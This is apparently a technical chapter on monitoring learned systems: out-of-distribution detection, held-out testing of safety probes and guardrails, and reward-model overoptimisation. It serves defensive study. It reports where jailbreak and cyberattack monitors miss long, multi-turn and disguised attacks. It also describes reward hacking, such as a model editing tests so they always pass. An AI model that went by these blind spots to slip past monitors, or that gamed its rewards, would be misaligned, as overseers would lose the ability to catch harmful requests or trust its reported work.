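Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that a generative model can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to new images of the kind it was trained on. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle images, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a more likely image. The average was 3.464 for new CIFAR-10 images and 2.389 for house numbers. Over the 3,072 values in each image, the gap adds up to about 3,300 bits, so the model assigned a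 typical house-number image a density around 2³³⁰⁰ times higher.

Two other types of generative model gave the same ordering, and averaging five Glow models didn't help. However, a model trained on house numbers did not favour CIFAR-10. Images of a single colour scored best, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model.

For example, suppose a Gaussian distribution has 1,000 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density at distance r from the origin is proportional to e^(−r²/2), so it is highest at the origin. But the squares of the 1,000 coordinates add up to about 1,000, give or take 45, which puts almost every sample near r = √1000, or 31.6. The density at the origin is about e⁵⁰⁰ times the density at a typical sample, yet samples practically never fall close to the origin.

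Most samples from a 1,000-dimensional standard Gaussian lie about 31.6 from the centre, even though the density is highest at the centre. This is because the volume of a thin shell at distance r grows in proportion to r⁹⁹⁹, and this volume multiplied by the density peaks at about 31.6. If the coordinates were deviations from mid-grey, the centre would be a blank grey image, and a test that rejected only low densities would give it the best possible score.

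Images of house numbers fit this pattern. Nalisnick and colleagues found that pixel values in these images had roughly the same averages as those in CIFAR-10 but varied less. We can imitate this in the Gaussian example with unfamiliar data whose coordinates have a standard deviation of 0.8. These samples lie about 25.3 from the origin, and their density under the original model is typically e¹⁸⁰ times that of familiar samples.

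Nalisnick and colleagues also raised the likelihood of images by reducing their contrast. A fogged lens reduces contrast too, so a warehouse density model might score foggy frames as more normal than clear ones.

### Would a perfect density model solve the problem?

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, argue that even a perfect density model could make this mistake. If P is the model and Q is the distribution of the new images, then:

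average ln P(x) over Q = −D(Q‖P) − H(Q)

D(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly P fits Q. H(Q) is the entropy of Q, which measures how varied the new images are. A poor fit lowers the likelihood, but low variety raises it. In the Gaussian example, where the model is perfect, its poor fit to the unfamiliar data lowers their average log-likelihood by 43, but their lower entropy raises it by 223, so it ends up 180 higher than that of the familiar data.

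One remedy is to divide the likelihood by that of a second, more general model, which cancels the entropy term on average. The second model might be an image compressor or a network trained on millions of unrelated pictures. To choose a suitable one, developers need some idea of what unfamiliar images will look like.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that entropy may not be the whole explanation. If the distribution behind CIFAR-10 could never produce a house number, a perfect model would assign house numbers zero density and detect them all. Real models don't, so poor fit is probably part of the problem. Either way, developers can't obtain a perfect model and can't treat high likelihood as evidence that an image is familiar.

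### The typicality test

In the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, a sensible test would reject points that are too close to the origin as well as points that are too far away. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this into a test for any model that can calculate likelihoods. It takes a batch of M new images and compares their average negative log-likelihood with the average H for the training images:

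|average of −ln p(x) over the batch − H| ≤ ε

The test flags a batch as unfamiliar if the difference exceeds ε, a threshold chosen so that about 99% of held-out familiar batches would pass.

The results depended heavily on the images, the batch size and the model. This table gives the share of unfamiliar batches that the test flagged, while it flagged at most 5% of familiar ones:

| Model and training images | Unfamiliar images | 2 per batch | 10 per batch | 25 per batch |
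|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN, clothing | Letters | 1% | 1% | 1% |

When Glow was trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of batches from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, even with 150 images per batch. When Glow was trained on celebrity faces, the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 images matched those of faces so closely that no threshold could separate the two sets of images.

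The Gaussian example also shows why a correct likelihood isn't enough. A point with 31.6 in its first coordinate and zero in the other 999 lies at the typical distance from the mean, so it passes the test. But its first coordinate is 31.6 standard deviations from the mean, which should essentially never happen. The test reduces each image to one number, and many strange images can have the same number as ordinary ones.

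A test that needs a batch of 25 independent photographs of different children is also hard to use on the warehouse robot, which has to react to one child. Twenty-five consecutive frames from its camera wouldn't work instead, because they aren't independent.

### When can unfamiliar inputs be detected at all?

These failures concern particular methods, and a better method might avoid them. Learning theory addresses whether any method could work in general. In the standard set-up, a detector learns only from familiar inputs. Later, a share α of its inputs comes from an unfamiliar distribution, and it has to tell these inputs from the familiar ones. Detection is learnable if a single method, given enough familiar data, can get arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions that might occur.

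Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that out-of-distribution detection cannot be learned in general if the familiar and unfamiliar distributions can overlap. When both can produce the same frame, the best decision depends on how often each does so, but the training data contain no information about the unfamiliar distribution.

Earlier work proved that detecting unfamiliar inputs can be impossible even when they don't overlap with familiar ones, but only under some conditions on the detector, including limited flexibility. Garov and Chaudhuri removed those conditions in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025). They showed that if the only restriction is that the familiar and unfamiliar distributions don't overlap, detection isn't learnable, even if the amount of data needed can depend on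 the distributions. No method can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) for every such pair of distributions, where α is the fraction of inputs that are unfamiliar. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, this bound is 9%, while a detector that accepts everything is wrong 10% of the time.

If there are a million kinds of scene, each labeled with a number that reveals nothing about it, and a random half are familiar and equally likely to occur while the rest are unfamiliar, a detector trained on 10,000 familiar scenes will have seen about 9,900 of the 500,000 familiar kinds.

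For any other kind, the detector has nothing to go on:

- If it rejects all kinds it hasn't seen, it catches every unfamiliar scene but also rejects 98% of familiar ones.
- If it accepts them all, it misses every unfamiliar scene.
- If it rejects half of them at random, it misses half of the unfamiliar scenes and rejects 49% of the familiar ones.

Good–Turing estimation could correctly show that 98% of familiar scenes belong to kinds not yet seen, but it couldn't distinguish a familiar kind that hasn't appeared yet from an unfamiliar one.

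More data would eventually solve the problem in this example. After five million familiar scenes, fewer than 1 in 10,000 new familiar scenes would be of an unseen kind, so the detector could safely reject any kind of scene it hadn't seen. But if there is no limit on the number of kinds, there is always a larger example for which five million scenes would be too few.

Restrictions on what may arrive can make detection learnable again. If similar numbers meant similar scenes, and unfamiliar scenes were never close to familiar ones, each training scene would also vouch for its neighbours. The table lists what the two papers proved about several restrictions, assuming no overlap:

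| What developers may assume | Is detection learnable? |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | No |
| The number of possible inputs is finite | Yes, if the detector is flexible enough |
| A gap of known size separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs | Yes |
| The density of familiar or unfamiliar inputs changes smoothly, within a known limit | Yes |
| Familiar inputs fill a convex region | Not in general, in two or more dimensions |
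| They fill a convex region and have a density | Yes, but no fixed sample size is enough for every case |

Assuming the familiar region is convex makes the convex hull of the sample relevant again. Garov and Chaudhuri describe familiar inputs that lie almost entirely on the edge of a circle, with a tiny share inside. The hull of any finite sample touches the edge only at the sampled points, so nearly every new familiar input falls outside it. Requiring the inputs to have a density rules this case out, because the edge has no area and would therefore have zero probability.

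A problem can count as learnable even if learning it would take an impossible amount of data. A digital camera can produce only finitely many frames, so it meets the second condition in the table, but there are about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ possible 224 by 224 colour images with 256 levels per colour channel. The known gap has a similar problem. Suppose familiar images are spread evenly through a ball of 26 dimensions and the gap is a tenth of the ball's radius. If each training image covers only the points within that distance of it, covering the whole ball takes at least 10²⁶ images.

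These theorems concern guarantees that hold for every allowed pair of distributions, so they don't rule out a detector that works well in one warehouse. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties. To rely on this, engineers have to say which properties their site has and give evidence for them. A locked gate and a list of approved vehicles could support the claim that only certain things will appear in front of the camera, which the training images alone can't do.

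### No formula for a person

A huge number of possible inputs doesn't always prevent an exhaustive check. There are infinitely many lists of numbers, but programmers can prove that a sorting routine works on all of them without running it on each one. They can do this because they can state exactly what the routine should do, which is to return the same numbers in ascending order.

No one has a comparable statement for a person detector. A warehouse worker can understand "Raise the alarm if there is a person in the path," but that rule doesn't specify which combinations of 150,528 numbers should raise the alarm. Anyone who could specify them exactly could use that specification as a perfect detector in place of the learned monitor.

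Engineers can prove narrower properties. For a small enough network, verification software may be able to show that the alarm stays on even if any or all of the numbers in a particular frame change by one brightness level. Such a proof can cover about 10⁷¹⁸²⁰ pixel arrays. But if the person takes one step to the left, thousands of pixels change by much more than one level, and the proof no longer applies. The proof also depends on a human having labelled the original frame correctly.

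An image may not contain enough information to determine the right answer. A life-size poster of a worker and a real worker could produce the same frame, but the robot needs to stop only for the real one. If the lights fail, the frame could be black whether the aisle is empty or a child is standing in it. A full specification would therefore have to describe the scene as well as the image.

The set of possible inputs is just as hard to write down. The frames the camera can record depend on everything that might stand in front of it, in every position and light. A simulator can generate many of these scenes, but only from objects and conditions that somebody thought to include.

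Reward models have the same difficulty whenever "better" means more helpful or more honest. Developers have no program that can check whether a chatbot's reply to a worried user is kind without being flattering, so they have to ask people to judge a sample of replies. Formal mathematical proofs are an exception, because a proof checker can establish whether they are valid without a learned score.

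## Testing on kinds of input withheld from training

Developers can't list every input a monitor or reward model will receive, but they can simulate the arrival of a new kind by removing every example of one kind from the training data, training on the rest, and testing on the removed examples. The kind might be a site, a topic, a format or a type of camera fault. This test measures how often the model is wrong on unusual inputs, while a novelty score only indicates that an input is unusual.

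### How the test works

Suppose the warehouse engineers have labelled video from six sites. They train on five, test on the sixth, and repeat until they have withheld each site once. The miss rates are 2%, 2%, 3%, 3%, 4% and 28%. The average, 7%, is higher than the rate at five of the sites and far below the rate at the other, so the engineers should report the 28% as well.

If the engineers use the withheld site for any decision about the monitor, such as setting the alarm threshold or choosing between two networks, the test result will look too good. The rotation also produces six monitors, each trained on five sites, while the one in use is usually trained on all six. The test therefore evaluates the training method more than the finished monitor.

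The result estimates how well the monitor would do at a seventh site, provided that site differs from the six about as much as they differ from each other. For this purpose the sample size is six, however many frames each site supplied. Even good results at all six sites would be weak evidence, because a monitor that did badly at 39% of all sites would still do well at six randomly chosen ones about one time in 20. If only adults work at the six sites, the test gives no estimate for a shop with children in it. The strength of the argument therefore depends mostly on the choice of what to withhold.

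### A probe that failed on long prompts

A probe is a small classifier that takes another model's internal activations as input. It takes little extra compute to run because the larger model computes the activations anyway. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to flag prompts that ask the chatbot Gemini for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026).

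They trained on harmful and harmless examples of both short prompts and conversations with several turns. They set the alarm thresholds using only short prompts. Long prompts, known jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) and attacks disguised by a language model appeared only in the test. The short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens, or word pieces, while the long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000.

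The table compares four probes. The mean probe averages a score over all tokens, and the attention probe takes a weighted average with learned weights. The window probe calculates a weighted average for every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest.

| | In training? | Mean | Attention | Attention, also trained on long prompts | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | Yes | 13.7% | 10.0% | 9.4% | 8.6% |
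| Multi-turn attacks missed | Yes | 63.3% | 35.9% | 29.3% | 26.3% |
| Long attacks missed | Only for the third probe | 99.1% | 87.9% | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | No | 70.5% | 2.4% | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| Disguised attacks missed | No | 47.6% | 43.4% | 35.5% | 42.5% |
| False alarms on long harmless prompts | Only for the third probe | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

A test on short attacks alone would have made the mean and attention probes look tolerable, yet both missed nearly every long attack.

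For example, suppose each token of a harmful request scores 10, every other token scores −1, and the probe raises an alarm when the average is above 0. If 50 of a prompt's 100 tokens are harmful, the average is 4.5. If the same 50 tokens are part of a 900,000-token prompt, the average is about −1 and the probe raises no alarm. The highest average over any ten consecutive tokens is 10 in both cases.

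Taking the highest score can cause more false alarms on long harmless prompts, because they contain more text that could trigger one. One variant that kept only the highest-scoring tokens caught every long attack but flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. The window probe avoided most of these false alarms. Training on long prompts worked about as well and also reduced misses on multi-turn and disguised attacks by 7 to 8 percentage points, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

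Neither repair solved the other problems. The window probe still missed 42.5% of disguised attacks. It also missed 26.3% of multi-turn attacks, even though its training data included attacks of that kind, but only 2.4% of known jailbreaks, which it had not been trained on. Including some examples of a kind of attack in training therefore doesn't ensure that there are enough of them.

An average can hide failures on one kind of input. Kramár and colleagues ranked classifiers by a weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The attention probe scored 3.53% and the window probe 2.64%. A reader could hardly tell from these scores that one of the probes missed 88% of long attacks.

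The window probe's designers already knew that long prompts were a problem, and they selected the probe after comparing test results. Its 3.0% figure is therefore good evidence that developers can fix a weakness once they have found it, but weaker evidence about how the probe would perform on a kind of prompt that nobody has thought of.

### Why did guardrails fail on new prompts?

Guardrails are monitors that classify prompts to a chatbot as safe or harmful. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from published collections and 145 prompts written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best accuracy on the published prompts, at 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2's accuracy fell by only 6.5 percentage points. Young suggests it may be the better choice where developers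 expect new attacks.

However, the two sets also differ in their mix of harmful and safe prompts. The published set had 800 harmful prompts and 500 safe ones, while the new set had 135 harmful prompts and 10 safe ones. A guardrail that lets nearly everything through will score much worse on the new set even if its behaviour hasn't changed. The last column below gives the drop we would expect from the mix alone, if each guardrail had kept its overall accuracy on harmful prompts and on safe prompts in both sets.

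| Guardrail | Published prompts | New prompts | Drop | Drop expected from the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 points | 2.9 points |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 points | 23.8 points |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 points | 5.0 points |

The mix accounts for nearly all of LlamaGuard's drop and almost none of Qwen3Guard's. Working back from the reported accuracies, Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful published prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones. (The range depends on how many of the ten safe prompts it got right.)

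Granite Guardian caught about half of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its small drop on the new ones is little reason to choose it. It caught more of the new ones than Qwen3Guard, but it also got a third of all safe prompts wrong, compared with 9% for Qwen3Guard. In 11.1% of cases it answered the prompt instead of classifying it.

That leaves newness and difficulty as explanations for Qwen3Guard's result. It may have learned the published prompts, or very similar ones, during training. The new prompts may also be harder, and Young acknowledges a possible bias towards styles of attack that seemed likely to succeed. One way to find out would be to test Qwen3Guard on fresh prompts written in the style of the published collections. If it still caught about 90% of them, newness alone would not explain the result. Whatever the cause, its high benchmark score did not predict that it would miss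 roughly two-thirds of the new harmful prompts.

### The same test prompts, with and without a topic in training

A cleaner design keeps the test prompts fixed and changes only the training data, so that difficulty and mix cancel out. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, did this with a small guardrail. They removed four randomly chosen risk topics from its training data and compared it with a version trained on everything. The table gives F1 scores for detecting harmful prompts, where 100 is perfect:

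| Topic | In training | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| False or misleading information | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

On three of the four topics, the guardrail did about as well without any examples as with them. Copyright was the exception, perhaps because a request to copy a book has little in common with requests to hurt or deceive someone, though the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

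The withheld prompts differed from the training data only in topic. They came from the same collection and followed the same labelling rules. When Islam and Surdeanu changed the whole training collection, performance fell more. On the same test prompts from a collection called WildGuardMix, the largest version of their guardrail scored 87.7 after training on WildGuardMix, 79.0 after training on a second collection and 67.5 after training on a third. Some of that drop may reflect different ideas of what counts as harmful. But a chatbot's real users won't write like the contributors to any one collection, so results on new topics alone probably overstate how well a guardrail will perform in deployment.

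### Withholding whole sources

*RH-Detect* indicates how much a random split can overstate a monitor's performance. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined eleven public data sets on reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the intended task, for example by editing a test so that it always passes. They then trained a small language model on six of the data sets to detect such behaviour.

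When Quan and colleagues trained the detector on all six sources, its AUROC on other examples from those sources was 0.997. When they withheld one source at a time, it averaged 0.895. The test sets weren't identical, so the difference only roughly measures the effect of withholding a source. They point out that a random split lets a detector exploit a source's recurring templates, formatting and labelling habits. Some sources also pair an honest answer with a cheating answer to the same prompt, and a careless split can put that prompt in both training and test data.

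The average of 0.895 was still higher than the 0.859 that the same model scored before this training. AUROC rose on five of the six sources, by between 0.005 and 0.239, but fell from 0.869 to 0.729 on the sixth. The lowest score on any source was 0.716 before training and 0.729 afterwards, so a developer concerned about the worst case would have gained almost nothing.

Detectors did even worse when the format changed, although each was almost perfect on the format it was trained on. Training on free-form answers lowered AUROC on multiple-choice examples from 0.587 to 0.445, and training on multiple-choice examples lowered AUROC on free-form answers from 0.783 to 0.492.

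Quan and colleagues also tested six larger language models as detectors without training them for the task. They withheld nothing in this test, but the results showed a similar weakness when broken down by source. Four of the five models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on two sources of long, multi-turn records of AI agents using tools. Qwen 3.5 Flash's accuracy, for example, fell from 96.1% to 80.2%. The four models' detection rates fell by about 25 to 28 points.

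The fifth model, GPT-5 Nano, did better on the tool-use records than on the rest. The sources also differ in length, task and labelling, so we can't tell whether tool use itself causes the difficulty. For someone who wants to monitor agents, though, the score on these two sources is more relevant than the overall score.

### A robot monitor and a black rectangle

Visual monitors can be tested the same way, by withholding some kinds of image change from training. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) ran OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements, in a simulator. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle reduced its successes from 57 to 17 out of 100 attempts. Mahato and Ren then trained a probe on OpenVLA's activations to recognise the steps just before a failure.

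On failed attempts with the rectangle, the probe's AUROC was 0.972. When Mahato and Ren shifted the camera image instead, without retraining the probe, the AUROC was 0.689. Changing the colours caused no failures in 100 attempts, so they could not calculate an AUROC. A withheld condition is useful for testing a hazard monitor only if it produces hazards. Mahato and Ren recommend using separate data to choose how strongly to change the image, so that some attempts succeed and others fail.

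The 0.972 figure doesn't show that the probe would work on new attempts. The training and test runs used the same five tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the probe may partly have learned to recognise familiar runs. The shifted images also somewhat resembled the training images, because the shift filled the exposed edge with black pixels. Mahato and Ren propose a stricter protocol that uses different starting positions in the test and runs separate tests for new seeds, new tasks and new image changes.

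Despite its high AUROC, the probe also gave so many warnings that a robot that stopped for each one would be hard to use. With a threshold set at the 95th percentile of scores on undisturbed runs, it averaged 3.32 warnings per run on those same runs. Some may have been justified, since OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 undisturbed attempts.

### Reward models on unfamiliar prompts and answers

For a reward model, developers can withhold kinds of prompt, kinds of answer, or all answers from a particular chatbot. In 2023, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, separated the effect of prompts from that of answers. They took a reward model that had learned to compare English summaries and translated the texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. Its accuracy at picking the preferred summary was:

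| | English summaries | Translated summaries |
|---|---|---|
| English texts | 72.3% | 65.7% |
| Translated texts | 70.3% | 64.4% |

Unfamiliar answers lowered the reward model's accuracy more than unfamiliar prompts did. Translating the summaries removed about 30% of the model's advantage over guessing, which would be right 50% of the time.

The same year, Clymer, Baker and colleagues built 69 pairs of training and test sets in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* and showed how much a reward model's apparent generalisation depends on the pair. A reward model trained to judge answers about Python programming was 84% accurate on questions about US history, but Clymer and colleagues call such results misleading. Their reward models tended to give higher scores to text that a language model assigns high probability, and good answers often have high probability too.

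They therefore wrote test cases in which the two lead to different choices. In some, the prompt mentions a payment for disobeying the instruction, and the reward models often preferred the disobedient answer. Even the better training methods scored close to or below chance on six of the 15 hardest pairs. A developer who withheld only history from training would have missed the failures on the payment cases and trusted the reward model.

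Later work has found the same dependence. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a 2025 survey, describes a reward model for mathematical reasoning steps that also worked in physics and chemistry but did much worse in psychology and history. *Divergent Paths* (2026) tested a reward model that scores records of AI agents at work. On agents withheld from training, its AUROC rose from 0.795 when trained on one agent to 0.835 when trained on two, close to the 0.86 it reached on familiar agents. On withheld benchmarks, it did no better than an untrained version, however many benchmarks were in training, and adding more agents would not have helped.

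Some results for visual reward models are better. *SoliReward* (2025) reports 78.5% accuracy on familiar data and 80.1% on unfamiliar data when judging physical errors and distortions in generated video. The unfamiliar videos were presumably easier to judge, since there is no obvious reason for novelty to help. Differences in difficulty between test sets can hide or exaggerate a loss of accuracy on unfamiliar data.

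For robots, one change of conditions in *Rewarding DINO* (2026) reduced accuracy by only 0.002, but the paper describes it as challenging to score drawer-closing after training only on drawer-opening. *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models* (2025) withholds three whole tasks from training and warns that a reward model that ranks moments correctly on a new task may still be unable to guide a robot to complete it.

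All these tests use a fixed set of answers or recordings, so they don't cover the answers a policy finds when it is optimised against the reward model.

### Deciding what to withhold

A test set from a different benchmark may still contain the same kinds of input as the training set. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *DRAFT*, trained monitors for AI agents on one benchmark and tested them on two others. The monitors did well on one of these, but Wang and colleagues note that it closely resembles the training benchmark, so the result is little evidence of how the monitors handle unfamiliar inputs. When they instead trained on a more artificial benchmark and tested on the original training benchmark, a conventionally trained monitor failed almost completely.

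Developers can check for the most obvious overlap between training and test prompts by comparing their words. Islam and Surdeanu did this for every pair of collections they used. In the worst case, about 10% of the test prompts had nearly the same words as a prompt in the supposedly different training collection. This check takes little compute, but it won't catch paraphrases.

The choice of which kinds to withhold should start from how inputs in operation are likely to differ from the training data. The warehouse engineers might withhold sites, camera models, lighting conditions and postures in separate tests, because a monitor that works in a new building may still miss someone squatting. If there are many kinds, picking some at random makes it harder to select only easy ones. The engineers should also leave at least one kind unused until they have finished the design, and repeat the tests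 when the monitored system changes.

A team can withhold only inputs it has recorded. If it has no video of children, it could remove everyone shorter than 160 cm from the training data and test the monitor on those people. If the miss rate rises as height falls, the team has good reason not to trust the monitor around children. A flat miss rate would be mildly reassuring, but the team still wouldn't know whether the monitor would detect a child crawling out from under a shelf.

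## Reward models when a policy is optimised against them

A reward model can do well on held-out prompts and still fail in use, because training a policy against it changes the answers it has to score. Developers fit the reward model to human comparisons of answers from one version of a chatbot, then train a new version to score highly. The new version produces more of whatever scored well, whether or not the score was right, so the reward model soon has to score answers that were rare or absent in its training data. The score can keep rising while the answers get worse, a form of reward hacking also known as overoptimisation.

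### How a rare mistake becomes common

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n answers and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is in a style that the reward model wrongly scores above all others. With the same prompts, chatbot and reward model, users see that style 0.1% of the time when the chatbot writes one answer per prompt, 1.6% of the time when it writes 16, and 63% of the time when it writes 1,000.

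Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. Developers usually maximise the score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, and the best policy under this objective has a simple form:

new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(score/β)

If β is 0.1 and the reward model scores the rare style 0.69 points above everything else, the style's probability rises from 0.001 to about 0.5. A fairly small error can cause this, because a lead of 0.69 points corresponds to a prediction that raters would choose the style 67% of the time.

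Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, observed a shift of this kind in a chatbot trained to be helpful. About 8% of the answers in the human comparisons were lists, and lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers. With most of the reward models they tried, about half of the chatbot's answers were lists after training.

### The coverage coefficient

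The coverage coefficient measures how far the answers have moved from the data. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, define it as an expected probability ratio:

C = average of P_new(answer) / P_data(answer), over answers drawn from the new policy

P_data is the policy that produced the data, and the average also runs over prompts. If the two policies are identical, C is 1. For a style with probability 0.001 in the data and 0.5 after training, and no other change, it is:

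C = 0.5 · (0.5/0.001) + 0.5 · (0.5/0.999) ≈ 250

A sample of 10,000 answers from the data policy would contain about ten in that style, so raters have judged only about ten examples of a style that the new policy uses in half of its answers.

Ten comparisons can mislead. If raters prefer an ordinary answer to one in the rare style 70% of the time, there is still about a 5% chance that the rare style wins at least six of its ten comparisons. If the data contain 100 such bad styles, each with ten comparisons, around five of them will look better than ordinary answers, and a policy trained on the scores will move towards those five.

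Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, proved that a single comparison can be enough to produce a poor policy. In their example there are three possible answers, and more than half of the data concern the best one. A bad answer appears in only one comparison and happens to win it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, then shifts too much probability to the bad answer, as do several related methods. For data sets of any size, there are cases where the resulting policy has at least a 10% chance of falling short of the best one by more than 0.15 on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

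Training can also remove a good answer from a policy that was already using it, if that answer is rare in the data and loses its few comparisons by chance. Rashidinejad and Tian's method, POWER, solves their example with the bad answer but not the one with the good answer, so they added a procedure that keeps the policy's original preferences wherever there are few comparisons.

### What a bounded coefficient guarantees

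Theorems from offline reinforcement learning, which studies learning from a fixed data set, show what a small coefficient is worth. Huang and colleagues cite one for policies trained on N human comparisons. With a suitably cautious training method, the new policy falls short of any competing policy by at most roughly:

e^(2R) · C / √N

R is the range of possible rewards and C is the competing policy's coverage coefficient. The theorem implies that training will do nearly as well as the best policy that the data represent well. There may be a better policy that the data represent poorly, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find it. The theorem assumes that the true reward is among the functions the reward model could learn, and it doesn't guarantee that the reward model scores any particular answer correctly.

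The bound grows with C and shrinks with √N, so a coefficient 100 times as large requires 10,000 times as many comparisons for the same bound. The bound's numerical value is useless for most reward models. If rewards range over 5 points, e^(2R) is about 22,000, and the bound would permit a shortfall of 220 points even with a perfect coefficient of 1 and 10,000 comparisons.

Bounding the probability ratio is also stricter than is necessary for training. The ratio becomes infinite if the new policy ever produces an answer that the data policy never would, even if the reward model scores that answer correctly. Training also depends only on differences between scores, so a reward model that overrates every answer by 3 points does no harm. Rashidinejad and Tian therefore use a weaker condition called single-policy concentrability. It limits how large a reward model's error on the reward gap between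 the new policy and a baseline policy can be, relative to its typical error on the pairs that raters compared.

For example, suppose reward depends only on length and rises by a fixed amount per word. The answers in a compared pair typically differ by 50 words. The baseline policy writes 150 words, while the new policy writes 500, more than any answer in the data. The probability ratio is infinite, but the gap of 350 words is only seven times the typical gap, so an error of 0.1 points on a typical pair grows to 0.7 points. This limit is usable only if reward keeps rising at the same rate. If raters lose patience after 300 words, none of the comparisons would show it, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

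The KL penalty limits the ratio as well. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under the penalty can't make any answer more than e^(1/β) times as likely as the starting policy does. The paper proves that developers can then train on the plain reward estimates, without lowering uncertain ones, as long as the data cover the best policy. The limit is about 2.7 when β is 1, but it rises to about 22,000 when β is 0.1, which would allow the 500-fold increase in the example. The penalty also measures distance from the starting policy, which may not be the policy that produced the comparisons.

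### Why nobody can simply measure it

Huang and colleagues use the coefficient in proofs, but it is difficult to measure for a real chatbot because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its words. Suppose an answer contains 20 places where two phrasings are equally good. The data policy chooses between them at random, and the new policy always picks the same one. The ratio of the new policy's probability to the data policy's doubles at each place, so the coefficient is about a million, although the answers mean the same as before.

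Grouping answers by style avoids this but can hide a problem, since grouping can never raise the coefficient and may lower it a lot. If we count only whether an answer is a list, the change that Eisenstein and colleagues observed gives a coefficient of 0.5²/0.08 + 0.5²/0.92, or about 3.4. The coefficient would be just as low if the new lists were much worse than the old ones or contained nothing but padding. The choice of groups matters here for the same reason that the choice of kinds matters in an estimate of unseen mass.

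Sampling gives unreliable estimates of the average ratio for full texts. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio is normally distributed across the new policy's answers with a standard deviation of 5, which is plausible for answers of several hundred words. The average ratio then depends mainly on answers whose log ratio is about five standard deviations above the mean, and only about one answer in 3.5 million is that extreme. An estimate from 10,000 answers would almost certainly be far too low. Developers also need the data policy's probabilities, which they may not have if the comparisons include answers by people or by another company's chatbot.

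### Disagreement between reward models

A more practical approach is to train several reward models and use the spread of their scores for an answer as a novelty score. The models should give similar scores where the training comparisons leave little doubt about the right score. Elsewhere their scores depend partly on the random choices made in training, so a large spread suggests that the answer is unlike the training data.

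Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested two ways of using this spread with ensembles of five reward models:

worst-case score = lowest of the five scores

variance-penalised score = mean − λ · variance

The table shows both, along with the plain mean, for three invented answers. It uses λ = 0.5, which worked best in their best-of-n experiments.

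| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and good | 1.5, 2, 2, 2, 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.95 |
| Bad, fools one model | 6, 1, 2, 1, 2 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.68 |
| Bad, fools all five | 4.5, 5, 5, 5, 5.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.95 |

The mean ranks the second answer above the first because of a single inflated score, while both cautious scores correctly rank the first answer higher. None of the three methods detects the problem with the last answer.

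Coste and colleagues used a larger "gold" reward model in place of human raters, both to label the training comparisons and to evaluate the results, so they could tell when the policy was really getting worse. They also flipped 25% of the labels because human raters often disagree. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, neither cautious score led to overoptimisation, but the mean did when labels were noisy. Final performance was up to about 75% better than with a single reward model.

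In reinforcement learning, the cautious scores alone reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to do the same, which made the policy considerably worse.

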